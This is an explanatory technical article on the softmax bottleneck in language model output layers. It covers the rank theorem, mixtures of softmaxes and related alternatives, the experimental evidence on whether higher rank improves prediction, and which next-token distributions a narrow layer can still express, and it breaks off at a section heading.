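# The softmax bottleneck: how the output layer limits what a language model can express

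## What does the rank limit say, and why does it hold?

The softmax bottleneck is a limit that a language model's last step, the output layer, places on its predictions. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. In most current models, a large neural network condenses the text so far into a list of a few thousand numbers, and the much simpler output layer turns that list into probabilities for a vocabulary that may hold a quarter of a million items. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) proved in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that the output layer cannot produce every set of predictions. If the true probabilities of a language vary from text to text in enough independent ways, some of the model's predictions must be wrong, and improving the large network cannot correct them all.

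### From a context to next-token probabilities

A language model predicts the next token from the context, which is the text before that token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. The network computes a hidden state h from the context. This is a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The output layer holds a learned vector w, also of d numbers, for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. To score a token, the layer multiplies h and w entry by entry and adds up the products. This dot product is the token's logit.

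Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

P(token i | context) = exp(h·wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(h·wⱼ)

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words and the context "So long and thanks for". Softmax turns logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. In real models, the vocabulary is far larger than the hidden state. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) lists a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens and a hidden state of 2,560 numbers for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model Alibaba released in 2026, which makes 97 tokens for every number in the hidden state.

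Training sets the token vectors and all the numbers inside the network. The training program shows the model a text and, at each position, computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. In the four-word example the loss is 0.82 if "all" comes next and about 2.5 if "that" does. The program then computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change with a small change in each adjustable number, and moves every number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient for each logit is the model's probability for that token, minus 1 if that token came next. If "all" came next, the gradient is −0.56 for its logit and 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 for the other three, so a step against the gradient raises the logit for "all" and lowers the others.

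Over many occurrences of the same context, the average loss is lowest when the model's probability for each token equals the frequency with which that token follows the context. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) states this for a whole training set. An exact match is therefore the target of training, and the bottleneck theorem is about whether the model can achieve it.

Researchers usually report prediction error as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four tokens has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing it only between models that split text the same way.

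### The theorem and its proof

The proof uses one idea from linear algebra, the rank of a matrix. The rank is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. The rows (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (3, 6, 9) form a matrix of rank 1, because the second and third are multiples of the first. A matrix can have a million different rows and still have rank 5, if five linearly independent rows can be multiplied and added to produce all the others.

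Yang and colleagues treat a language as a list of N contexts, each with its true distribution over the next token. They put the logarithms of these probabilities into a matrix A, with one row per context and one column per token. They ask whether any setting of the model's parameters reproduces every row.

The model's hidden states for N contexts form a matrix H with N rows and d columns, and its token vectors form a matrix W with V rows and d columns. The product HWᵀ contains all the logits. Each of its rows is a weighted sum of the same d rows of Wᵀ, with the entries of a hidden state as the weights, so HWᵀ has rank at most d however many contexts there are. A deeper or more sophisticated network has the same limit, because the network only chooses the weights. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) restates the bound for transformers,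 saying that the matrix of logits for any collection of inputs has rank at most the width.

Logits need not equal log-probabilities, though, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities that softmax produces. In the textbook example, adding 10 to all four logits multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. No other change preserves the probabilities, because the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, and keeping every difference the same means shifting all the logits by the same amount. The logit matrices that reproduce the language exactly are therefore A and every matrix formed by adding a constant to each row of A, where the constant can differ between rows.

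These shifts change the rank by at most 1. Every row of a shifted matrix is a row of A plus a multiple of the single row (1, 1, …, 1), so a shift can raise the rank by at most 1. A is itself a shift of the shifted matrix, so a shift can also lower the rank by at most 1. Every logit matrix that matches the language therefore has rank at least rank(A) − 1, while the model's logit matrix has rank at most d. If d is smaller than rank(A) − 1, the model gets the distribution wrong for at least one context.

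Yang and colleagues also show that a match exists if and only if d is at least the smallest rank among all the shifted versions of A. Subtracting each row's average from its entries gives a centred matrix, which has this smallest rank because every shifted version of A gives the same centred matrix, and centring is linear, so it cannot raise the rank. Each row of the centred matrix sums to zero, so its rank is at most V − 1, and a width of V − 1 is enough for any language.

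The theorem makes two assumptions. The first, which the impossibility result needs, is that all the true probabilities are above zero, because zero has no logarithm and softmax never outputs an exact zero. Yang and colleagues defend this by pointing to errors and flexibility in natural language. Raw counts from a corpus violate it, because a context that occurs once has a frequency of 1 for one token and 0 for the rest. The second assumption is that the network is a universal approximator, able to give each context whatever hidden state the solution requires. Only the converse, that a wide enough model can succeed, depends on this. The theorem covers a finite list of contexts, which is no real restriction, since an infinite language contains finite lists and the limit already applies to those.

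The blog post *Understanding the Mixture of Softmaxes (MoS)* feeds 2,048 random hidden states through an untrained output layer of width 32 with 1,000 tokens, and estimates the rank of the resulting matrix at 34. This is the predicted rank for log-probabilities, because a bias (a fixed number for each token, added to its logit) raises the rank from 32 to 33, and the normalisation in softmax can add one more. The post gives 32, or perhaps 33, as the expected rank and attributes the excess to numerical error.

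### A three-token example

Take a language with three tokens and three contexts, in which each context favours a different token. The distributions are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). With natural logarithms, A is:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | −0.693 | −1.386 | −1.386 |
| Context 2 | −1.386 | −0.693 | −1.386 |
| Context 3 | −1.386 | −1.386 | −0.693 |

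No row is a combination of the other two, so A has rank 3. The theorem then rules out any width below 2.

A model of width 1 cannot produce both distributions. Each token vector and each hidden state is a single number. Context 1 gives tokens 2 and 3 the same probability, and its hidden state is not zero because its distribution is not uniform. Tokens 2 and 3 must therefore have the same number. By the same reasoning applied to context 2, tokens 1 and 3 must also have the same number. All three tokens are then identical, so the model can only output 1/3 for each.

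This argument used only the first two contexts, whose rows form a matrix of rank 2. Godey and Artzi give the condition for an exact match as a rank of at most d + 1. These two rows meet that condition when d = 1, but no exact match exists. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. The rank of the centred matrix gives the correct width, because the two rows remain independent after centring and so need width 2.

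Width 2 is enough for all three contexts. The token vectors can be arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two different arrows is −1/2. In each context, the hidden state points along the favoured token's arrow and has length 0.462. The favoured token then gets a logit of 0.462, and the other two get −0.231. The gap of 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, so the favoured token is twice as likely as each of the others, and the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

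The same pattern holds for a vocabulary of any size. Suppose there are V tokens and V contexts, and each context gives a different token probability 2/(V + 1) and every other token 1/(V + 1). The rows of the centred matrix add up to zero, but any V − 1 of them are linearly independent, so matching these probabilities exactly requires a width of V − 1. For the vocabulary of Qwen3.5-4B, that is 248,319, but the model's width is 2,560.

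### Is natural language high-rank?

Nobody knows the true log-probability matrix A of English, so the theorem alone does not show that real models fall short. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that A has high rank for natural language, possibly as high as the vocabulary size. At the time, vocabularies reached about 100,000 tokens and model widths reached a few hundred.

Their first reason is that language depends heavily on context. After "north", the token "korea" is likely in a news article on international politics and unlikely in a textbook on American domestic history. This shows that rows of A differ, but it is weaker evidence that they are linearly independent. A single direction in the hidden state that makes the names of foreign countries more likely could account for this difference and many similar ones.

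They also argue that a low rank would mean that all semantic meanings can be made by adding and subtracting weighted amounts of a few hundred basic ingredients, and that linguistics and cognitive science offer no natural candidates for these. But the ingredients need not be concepts that anyone has named, and a 2026 model has thousands of dimensions. Their remaining reason is that their own high-rank model, which averages the probabilities from several softmaxes, predicted text better than conventional models on several benchmarks.

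Earlier researchers had seen low rank as helpful. In 2011 and 2012, Hutchinson, Ostendorf and Fazel built low-rank language models to improve how well models based on counts of short word sequences generalise from limited data.

Taken literally, the hypothesis is almost bound to be true, because the log-probabilities of a real language are unlikely to obey exact linear relations across a hundred thousand columns. Adding even a tiny amount of random noise to a matrix will almost surely give it the highest rank its shape allows. Rank therefore does not measure how much of the variation in A lies beyond the d dimensions the model can use, which is what matters for prediction.

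The language of V tokens shows that a huge shortfall in width can raise the loss very little. Suppose that a model ignores the context and gives every token probability 1/V, which it can do at any width by setting the hidden state to zero. With three tokens, its perplexity is 3, against 2.83 for a perfect model. With 248,320 tokens, its average loss exceeds the best possible by less than two millionths, a difference that no benchmark would detect. For other matrices of the same rank, the same shortfall could raise the loss far more.

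The theorem also doesn't show how often the errors occur or which tokens they affect. It guarantees only one mismatched context, which may be a string that nobody will ever write, because every row counts the same towards the rank of A however rare its context is. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, give theoretical bounds for the case in which only the most likely tokens need accurate probabilities. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* proposes testing the size of the error on real text directly, by fitting the best possible logit matrix of rank d to next-token frequencies from a corpus, with no network to constrain it, and measuring the error that remains.

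## Does mixing several softmaxes lift the limit and improve predictions?

A mixture of softmaxes removes the rank limit, and in 2018 it set records on two standard benchmarks for predicting text. Later experiments cast doubt on whether the higher rank caused the improvement.

### How the mixture works

Yang and colleagues kept the network and changed its last step. Their output layer computes K hidden states for each context instead of one, applies softmax to each, and takes a weighted average of the K distributions:

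P(token i | context) = Σₖ πₖ · exp(hₖ·wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hₖ·wⱼ)

The layer computes the hidden states hₖ and the weights πₖ from the network's final vector, g, which depends on the context. To get hₖ, it multiplies g by a learned matrix, a different one for each k, and applies the tanh function, which keeps every entry between −1 and 1. A separate small softmax computes the weights from g, so they are positive, add up to 1 and change with the context. All K softmaxes use the same token vectors, which hold many of the parameters in a model with a large vocabulary, so sharing them keeps down the mixture's size.

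The logarithm of an ordinary softmax probability is a dot product minus a term that depends only on the context, so the log-probabilities of a softmax model have rank at most d + 1. The logarithm of an average of softmaxes does not simplify in this way, so the rank can exceed d + 1.

Mixing can lift the rank limit only if it comes after the softmax. As a control, Yang and colleagues built a "mixture of contexts", which averages the K hidden states and then applies a single softmax. The average of K vectors of width d is another vector of width d, so this model is an ordinary softmax with a more elaborate network in front of it, and the rank limit still applies.

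A model of width 1 with three tokens shows the difference. Let the token vectors be 1, 0 and −1, and leave out the tanh for simplicity. A hidden state h then gives the logits h, 0 and −h, whose exponentials are eʰ, 1 and e⁻ʰ. The first and third multiply to 1, which equals the square of the second, so a single softmax always has p₁ × p₃ = p₂².

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax for h = ln 4 | 0.762 | 0.190 | 0.048 |
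| Softmax for h = −ln 4 | 0.048 | 0.190 | 0.762 |
| Average of the two distributions | 0.405 | 0.190 | 0.405 |
| Softmax for the average hidden state, h = 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

In the averaged distribution, p₁ × p₃ is 0.164 and p₂² is 0.036. No single softmax with these token vectors can produce this distribution, because such a softmax makes tokens 1 and 3 equally likely only at h = 0, where all three tokens are equally likely. The logarithms of the first three rows form a matrix of rank 3, while a single softmax of width 1 can produce a log-probability matrix of rank at most 2.

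A mixture still can't produce every distribution. Each softmax in this example has p₂ = √(p₁p₃), so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality any weighted average of them has p₂ ≤ √(p₁p₃). Token 2 can therefore never be more likely than both of the others, however many softmaxes the model averages. A similar argument covers any three different numbers on a line, and tokens with equal numbers always get equal probabilities. So no mixture of width 1 can match the three-context language of the previous section, where each token is the most likely in one context, even though the mixture can reach that language's rank.

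### The 2018 experiments

Yang and colleagues tested the mixture in recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and were the standard design for language models before transformers. On Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, they added it to AWD-LSTM, a leading model of the time, and adjusted the layer sizes to keep the number of parameters similar. Penn Treebank is a small collection of newspaper text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and WikiText-2 consists of Wikipedia articles. They also tested the mixture on 1B Word, which is far larger than either. In dynamic evaluation, the model keeps adjusting its parameters to the test text it has already read.

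| Test perplexity | Softmax | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 57.3 | 54.44 |
| Penn Treebank, dynamic evaluation | 51.1 | 47.69 |
| WikiText-2 | 65.8 | 61.45 |
| WikiText-2, dynamic evaluation | 44.3 | 40.68 |
| 1B Word | 42.77 | 37.10 |

On 1B Word, the mixture also had a lower perplexity on the training text than a single softmax, 36.39 against 41.47. Yang and colleagues infer that it fitted the data better rather than merely overfitting less. This is good evidence that the mixture has greater capacity, but it doesn't show that the capacity came from higher rank.

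The control model tests the effect of rank more directly, since it has as many parameters as the mixture. In runs without the final round of training, the control reached a test perplexity of 57.55 on Penn Treebank, compared with 58.95 for the softmax and 55.97 for the mixture. On WikiText-2, it did slightly worse than the softmax. On a set of telephone conversations, however, the control achieved most of the mixture's gain, with a perplexity of 33.29, compared with 34.66 for the softmax and 32.73 for the mixture.

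Yang and colleagues measured rank by stacking each model's log-probabilities for every position in the Penn Treebank test set into a matrix, then counting the singular values too large to be rounding error. Singular values measure how much of a matrix lies in each of its independent directions. The softmax, with width 400, had a rank of 400, and the control, with width 280, had a rank of 280. The mixture also had width 280, but its rank was 9,981 out of a possible 10,000.

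They also varied the number of softmaxes and kept the other settings fixed:

| Softmaxes (K) | Rank | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,467 | 58.62 |
| 5 | 8,930 | 57.36 |
| 10 | 9,973 | 56.33 |
| 15 | 9,981 | 55.97 |
| 20 | 9,981 | 56.17 |

Yang and colleagues read the table as strong support for the theory, because rank and accuracy rise together until the rank is nearly full. But the sizes of the changes don't fit this interpretation well. The mixture of three softmaxes had sixteen times the rank of the plain softmax, but its perplexity was only 0.33 lower. Going from 5 softmaxes to 15 raised the rank by only an eighth but lowered the perplexity by 1.39. The comparison is a little unfair to the small mixtures, because the settings held fixed were those of the best model, which had K = 15.

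The paper also tests whether the mixture stops helping where no bottleneck exists, using models that predict single characters. Their vocabulary is a few dozen characters at most, well below the model's width. On text8, a set of Wikipedia text reduced to letters and spaces, the softmax and the best mixtures both scored 1.49 bits per character. This is the paper's best evidence that the gains depend on a vocabulary larger than the width, although predicting characters differs from predicting words in many other ways.

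The mixture was also slower to train. With equal batch sizes, it took 1.9 times as long as the softmax on Penn Treebank, 2.5 times on WikiText-2 and 3.8 times on 1B Word. When each model used its own best settings on a single graphics processor, the mixture had to split batches because it used more memory, and it took 6.4 times as long on WikiText-2.

### Cheaper ways to raise the rank

If a high rank is all that matters, a model can get it without extra softmaxes. Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Sigsoftmax*, trace the limit to the fact that the logarithm undoes the exponential in softmax and leaves the logit itself. Their replacement multiplies each exponential by a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), before dividing by the sum:

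P(token i | context) = exp(zᵢ)σ(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)σ(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit. The logarithm of the numerator is 2zᵢ − log(1 + exp(zᵢ)), and its slope is near 2 for very negative logits and near 1 for large positive ones. In the one-dimensional example with h = ln 4, sigsoftmax gives probabilities of 0.853, 0.133 and 0.013. The product p₁ × p₃ is 0.011, while p₂² is 0.018, so sigsoftmax does not obey the equality p₁ × p₃ = p₂² that softmax must satisfy in this example.

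Sigsoftmax adds no parameters and almost no computation, and it raised the measured rank on Penn Treebank from 402 to 4,640. Predictions improved only slightly. Test perplexity fell from 57.0 to 56.6, which is within the variation between training runs, and from 50.5 to 49.2 with dynamic evaluation.

Applying a nonlinear function to the logits raises the rank, but it doesn't give the model more freedom in any one context, because the prediction still depends on the same d numbers. Similarly, a helix winds through three dimensions, but one number is enough to locate a point on it.

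In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities*, Ganea, Gelly and colleagues (2019) pass every logit through the same increasing function, made of 100,000 or more straight pieces whose slopes the model learns. Because the function is increasing, it never changes the order of the tokens for a given hidden state. A lookup finds the right piece for each logit, so the function adds little computation. On Penn Treebank, the layer lowered test perplexity from 58.37 to 57.25 and lengthened a pass through the training data from about 60 seconds to 70. A mixture of 15 softmaxes reached 56.43 but took 150 seconds. Ganea and colleagues call the mixture "several orders of magnitude" more resource-intensive, although in their own timings it was 2.5 to 4.6 times slower than softmax.

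They also tested the output layers without a language model. They drew 100,000 random distributions and fitted a separate hidden state to each, so that no network could limit the fit. In most settings, an increasing function fitted the distributions better than either a softmax or a mixture, and the gap was largest when the width was small and the vocabulary large. This shows that the output layer can limit accuracy, at least for random distributions, which lack the regularities that might make language easier to fit.

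Mixtape, which Yang and three colleagues published in 2019, aims to mix with less computation. It averages logits before a single softmax, as the control model does, but gives different tokens different weights. The average can then no longer be reduced to one hidden state, so the rank can exceed the width.

### Did the higher rank cause the gains?

Parthiban, Mao and Inkpen (2021), in *On the Softmax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models*, systematically tested the link between rank and accuracy. They generalised sigsoftmax into a family of functions with two adjustable settings, one for where the curve bends and one for its steepness below the bend. Different settings produce very different ranks in otherwise identical models. They trained models across a grid of settings and compared each model's rank with its test perplexity.

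Higher rank was associated with lower perplexity, with a correlation of 0.48 on Penn Treebank and 0.53 on WikiText-2. Without the outliers, the correlations dropped to 0.24 and 0.21, and Parthiban and colleagues conclude that the correlation is "fairly weak". These lower figures deserve some caution because the researchers kept only models whose perplexity fell within a one-point band, and narrowing the range of an outcome tends to weaken its correlations.

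Their direct comparison of output layers is more persuasive. They trained each model repeatedly from different random starting points and averaged the results:

| Output layer | Rank, Penn Treebank | Test perplexity | Rank, WikiText-2 | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 402 | 57.08 | 402 | 64.63 |
| Sigsoftmax | 5,113 | 57.05 | 6,634 | 64.35 |
| Generalised sigsoftmax | 8,904 | 57.00 | 10,122 | 64.50 |
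| Learned increasing function | 496 | 56.80 | 524 | 64.16 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 9,981 | 54.91 | 15,734 | 61.96 |

On Penn Treebank, generalised sigsoftmax had 22 times the rank of softmax but did not give significantly better predictions. The learned increasing function barely raised the rank but gave slightly better predictions than either version of sigsoftmax. Parthiban and colleagues conclude that a high rank is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for good predictions. Kanai and colleagues had already tested an output function that replaced the exponential with a cut-off at zero. It reached a rank of 8,243 on Penn Treebank, but its gradients were so unstable that its perplexity exceeded 1,000.

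The small gain from the learned function does not seem to depend on learning it. When Parthiban and colleagues froze the function's slopes at their random starting values, test perplexity on Penn Treebank was 56.82, against 56.81 with learned slopes. The frozen version fitted the training text worse than softmax did but the test text slightly better, so they attribute the gain to regularisation, meaning that distorting the logits reduced overfitting.

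The mixture's advantage is much larger, and it held up in their replication. To find its source, they first kept K at 15 on WikiText-2 and reduced dropout, a technique that limits overfitting by randomly zeroing numbers during training. The rank went up and test predictions got worse. This shows that rank can rise without improving predictions, but the extra overfitting could have hidden a benefit from the higher rank.

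In the published Penn Treebank models, the mixture's final vector g had 620 entries and the softmax's had 400, so the mixture could carry more information about the context into the output layer. Parthiban and colleagues trained a mixture with final and token vectors of width 280, and a softmax with vectors of width 340, which gave both models about 17.5 million parameters. They used the same batch size for both and tuned the regularisation of each. The mixture reached a test perplexity of 56.39 and the softmax 56.45, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.62).

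This is the strongest evidence against the rank explanation, although it comes from one small dataset. A tuned softmax of width 280 still did worse than the mixture, so the mixture made better use of a given width. But the matched result suggests that a wider softmax with as many parameters as the mixture works about as well. Parthiban and colleagues acknowledge that the two models might again perform differently in other settings.

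They also found that the models differ less than their measured ranks suggest. For each matrix of log-probabilities, they counted how many singular values were needed to account for 99.9% of the sum of their squares. On Penn Treebank, softmax needed 52, the mixture 81 and both versions of sigsoftmax 100. The rest of the mixture's 9,983 measured dimensions together account for at most 0.1% of the sum. At a threshold of 99.999%, the mixture does stand out, with 6,428 against 306 for softmax. But Ganea and colleagues point out that squared error in log-probabilities gives most weight to very unlikely tokens, so this extra variation may matter little for prediction.

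The bottleneck may still be harmful despite these results. A model can have a high rank and still be far from the true log-probability matrix, and these experiments show that raising the rank does not by itself bring it closer.

Mixtures of softmaxes need more compute and memory, which helps explain why the plain softmax stayed standard. A mixture of K softmaxes has to compute and store K probabilities for every vocabulary token at every position. With 15 softmaxes, that is 150,000 numbers per position for Penn Treebank and 3.7 million for the vocabulary of Qwen3.5-4B. For a developer with a fixed budget, widening the network is simpler.

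### Newer output layers in transformers

Two designs from 2026 change the output layer of transformers, the architecture behind current large language models. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) observe that about 60% of the tokens in a common training corpus have appeared earlier in the same context. They therefore add a second output that assigns probabilities to earlier positions in the text. A token's copying probability is the sum of the probabilities of the positions where it occurs. The model then averages the copying distribution and the ordinary softmax, using weights that depend on the context.

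Like the mixture of softmaxes, this method averages probabilities and so avoids the rank limit. It takes far less computation than the mixture, because its second output has one score per earlier position instead of one per vocabulary token. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, it adds about 3% to the computation. At that size, perplexity on documents unlike the training data fell by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

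In Godey and Artzi's experiment on a model with 135 million parameters, the second output lowered perplexity from 16.34 to 15.85. They then blocked the gradient that flows from the copying scores back into the network, which left the formula for the predictions unchanged. Perplexity was 16.22, so only about a quarter of the improvement remained. Most of the benefit therefore came from better training of the network, not from the wider choice of distributions. Godey and Artzi argue that earlier replacements, including the mixture and Mixtape, leave this training problem in place.

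They also trained models that predict single bytes, with a vocabulary of 257 and a width of 576, and found no gain from copying. The 2018 character-level test had a similar result. But a small vocabulary removes both the limit on expressible distributions and the training problem, so such tests cannot show which of them matters.

*MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) gives each token a unique sequence of, for example, four codes, each with 16,384 possible values, and predicts the codes one after another instead of scoring the whole vocabulary directly. A token's score is the product of its codes' probabilities, so the logarithm of the score is a sum of four terms, each with its own hidden state. Xue and colleagues derive a rank ceiling of up to four times the model's width, which is 8,192 instead of 2,048 for their models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

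The four-code model beat a standard transformer on nine of ten tasks at 1 billion parameters and on all ten at 3 billion. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, accuracy rose from 30.4% to 35.3% at 1 billion parameters and from 28.6% to 37.3% at 3 billion. Xue and colleagues credit the gains mainly to the higher rank limit, but they did not measure the rank their models reached. The design also makes tokens share parameters at both the input and the output, which could itself help. Each result comes from a single training run, and the larger standard model did worse on LAMBADA than the smaller one, so part of the apparent growth in the gain reflects a weak baseline. The pattern across sizes also fits the rank explanation poorly, because the new output layer brought no consistent improvement in the smallest models, where the standard limit is tightest (they have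 a width of 768 and the same vocabulary of 32,000 tokens).

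## Which next-token distributions can a narrow output layer still express?

A model whose width is far below its vocabulary size can approximate many sets of distributions as closely as desired, though it cannot match every set exactly. The width it needs depends on how much of each distribution must be correct. Two dimensions are enough to get the most likely token right, and 2k dimensions are enough to spread the probability evenly over any k tokens. Getting the exact probability of every token in a vocabulary of size V can require a width of V − 1.

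### Naming the likeliest token

Godey and Artzi prove that a width of 2 is enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, to any precision, however large the vocabulary. They place the token vectors at different points on the unit circle. In each context, the hidden state points in the same direction as the most likely token's vector, so its dot product with that vector is the largest. When the hidden state has length zero, every token has probability 1/V, and as the length grows, the most likely token's probability rises continuously towards 1. Its correct probability is always at least 1/V, so some length gives the right value. In principle, then, the bottleneck need not change the output of greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most likely token.

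The circle shows what is possible, but no real model could use it. If 248,320 tokens are evenly spaced around it, the favoured token's logit exceeds its neighbours' by about one part in three billion. Ordinary 32-bit numbers keep only about seven significant digits, which is too few to distinguish these logits. The hidden state would need a length of about 2.5 billion to give the favoured token a probability of 1/2, and its two neighbours would then get 0.23 each, even if they were implausible. Real models don't need such an extreme arrangement because they have thousands of dimensions.

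Other arrangements can prevent a token from ever being the single most likely one. This happens when its vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, which in a plane is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. A vector inside the hull is a weighted average of the others, so its logit is the same weighted average of their logits and cannot exceed the largest of them. For example, a fourth token placed at the centre of the three arrows in the earlier example always has a logit of 0. The other three logits always add up to 0, so at least one of them is 0 or more, and the fourth token can tie for first place but never win it.

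Demeter and colleagues described this effect in 2020 and found signs of it in small language models. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez tested for it in 7 language models and 143 translation models in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022). For each token, they searched for a hidden state that ranks it first. They started from the token's own vector and, whenever another token ranked first, reflected the hidden state across the boundary where the two tie. If this search failed, they used linear programming, which either finds a suitable hidden state or proves that none exists. Their method also accounts for biases, which can allow a token inside the hull to rank first or prevent one outside it from doing so.

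Only 13 models had tokens that could never be the most probable prediction, and all 13 were translation models rather than language models. The tokens were rare, noisy vocabulary entries, and Grivas and colleagues do not expect them to affect translation quality.

A narrow layer restricts complete rankings of the vocabulary much more severely. At width 2, the hidden states that give two tokens equal probability form a line through the origin. Four tokens make six pairs, and the six lines cut the plane into 12 sectors, each with its own ranking, so Grivas and colleagues count only 12 of the 24 rankings as reachable. By the same reasoning, ten tokens have at most 90 reachable rankings out of 3,628,800. For a vocabulary of V tokens, all rankings become reachable only at width V − 1.

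A mixture of softmaxes does not rescue a token inside the hull if the softmaxes share their token vectors, as they do in the design of Yang and colleagues. It might seem that it could, because averaging can turn a runner-up into a winner. The average of (0.55, 0.45, 0) and (0, 0.45, 0.55) is (0.275, 0.45, 0.275), for example. But the exponential function is convex, meaning that its value at an average is never more than the average of its values. If w is the average of other token vectors wᵢ with weights aᵢ, then for the hidden state hₖ of each softmax:

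exp(hₖ·w) ≤ Σᵢ aᵢ exp(hₖ·wᵢ)

Dividing both sides of the inequality by the sum in that softmax turns the exponentials into probabilities. The weights aᵢ are the same in every softmax, so the inequality still holds after the mixture averages the softmaxes. The token's final probability is therefore at most a weighted average of other tokens' final probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Giving each softmax its own token vectors would remove this restriction but add many more parameters.

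### Spreading probability over several tokens

Many contexts have more than one reasonable continuation. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, consider distributions that give k tokens probability 1/k each and all other tokens zero. They prove that an output layer can express every family of such distributions if and only if its width is at least 2k. The theorem assumes that the vocabulary has at least 2k + 2 tokens and is larger than the width. A layer of width 2,560 can therefore divide probability equally among any set of up to 1,280 tokens.

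Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so the theorem describes a limit. The token vectors and hidden states stay fixed while a common factor multiplying all the logits grows without bound, which drives the unwanted probabilities towards zero. Letting the vectors change as well would not lower the threshold.

To show that 2k dimensions are enough, Zucchet and colleagues give each token a different number t and the vector (t, t², …, t²ᵏ). The logits are then the values of a polynomial in t, and the hidden state holds its coefficients. For any k chosen tokens, some polynomial of degree 2k peaks at exactly those tokens and is lower everywhere else. For example, give six tokens the numbers 1 to 6 and choose tokens 2 and 5. The polynomial −(t − 2)²(t − 5)² is zero at the chosen tokens and negative at the rest. Doubling it, multiplying it out and dropping the constant, which has no effect on softmax,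 gives the hidden state (280, −138, 28, −2):

| Token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 168 | 0.0000 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.4998 |
| 3 | 192 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 192 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.4998 |
| 6 | 168 | 0.0000 |

Radon's theorem can be used to prove that a model needs at least 2k dimensions to rank every possible set of k tokens above all the rest. The theorem says that any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls meet. A point where they meet is a weighted average of each group's vectors, so with those weights, the two groups have the same average logit in every context. No hidden state can then give every token in one group a higher logit than every token in the other. If d is less than 2k, the smaller group has at most k tokens. In a large vocabulary, it can be filled out to k with tokens from outside both groups, and the model can never rank the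 resulting set above all the rest. When the smaller group has only one token, that token's vector lies inside the convex hull of the other group's vectors.

The polynomial arrangement is very fragile. Lowering the first entry of the hidden state in the example by 0.1%, from 280 to 279.718, turns the even split between tokens 2 and 5 into 0.70 and 0.30. A real network cannot produce hidden states with unlimited precision, so Zucchet and colleagues prove a second result that allows for errors. With random token vectors and a width of at least a constant times k log(V/k), the predictions stay close to the target even if each hidden state is off by a small amount in the worst possible direction. The allowable error shrinks as k grows. The theorem does not give a value for the constant, so it can't be used to calculate how many tokens a particular model can handle.

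Both theorems cover every possible set of k tokens, including sets whose tokens have nothing in common, but a language uses only a tiny fraction of these sets. The difficulty is in picking out arbitrary sets. An output layer of any width can spread probability widely, since a hidden state of zero does this.

Measurements on real text suggest that the 2k threshold is rarely an obstacle in large models. Godey and Artzi found that the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's predictions on web text was above 5 in a noticeable share of contexts. In natural-logarithm units, a uniform choice among about 150 tokens has an entropy of 5, and the threshold for 150 tokens is a width of about 300. Real distributions have long tails, though, so more than 150 tokens would have some meaningful probability.

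### Why ambiguous text is hard to predict

Zucchet and colleagues find that models predict ambiguous contexts less accurately, but width is only one of the causes they identify. A distribution over k tokens takes up about k times as much of the output layer's storage capacity as one that puts all its probability on a single token. It is slower to learn, because each of its tokens appears less often. Training also shows the model one sampled token at a time, which scatters logits that should be equal.

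To separate these causes, they trained small transformers on artificial text in which the previous two words determine the probabilities of the next. They based these probabilities on frequencies from a collection of simple stories, so they knew the true distributions. Among equally common contexts, the models made larger errors on the more ambiguous ones, and they gave some probability to words that should have had none. Training for longer or adding capacity helped all contexts about equally. Increasing the width helped the ambiguous contexts but made almost no difference to those with one likely continuation, as the theory predicts. Training on the full distributions instead of sampled words had the same effect, so this pattern alone does not identify the cause.

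That matters for their test on natural text, where they compared the predictions of OLMo-2 1B with those of the larger OLMo-2 13B. The predictions differed more in ambiguous contexts. But the larger model only approximates the true distribution, and they did not vary the width, so the result does not show how much of the difference comes from the output layer.

### Accurate probabilities for the top tokens

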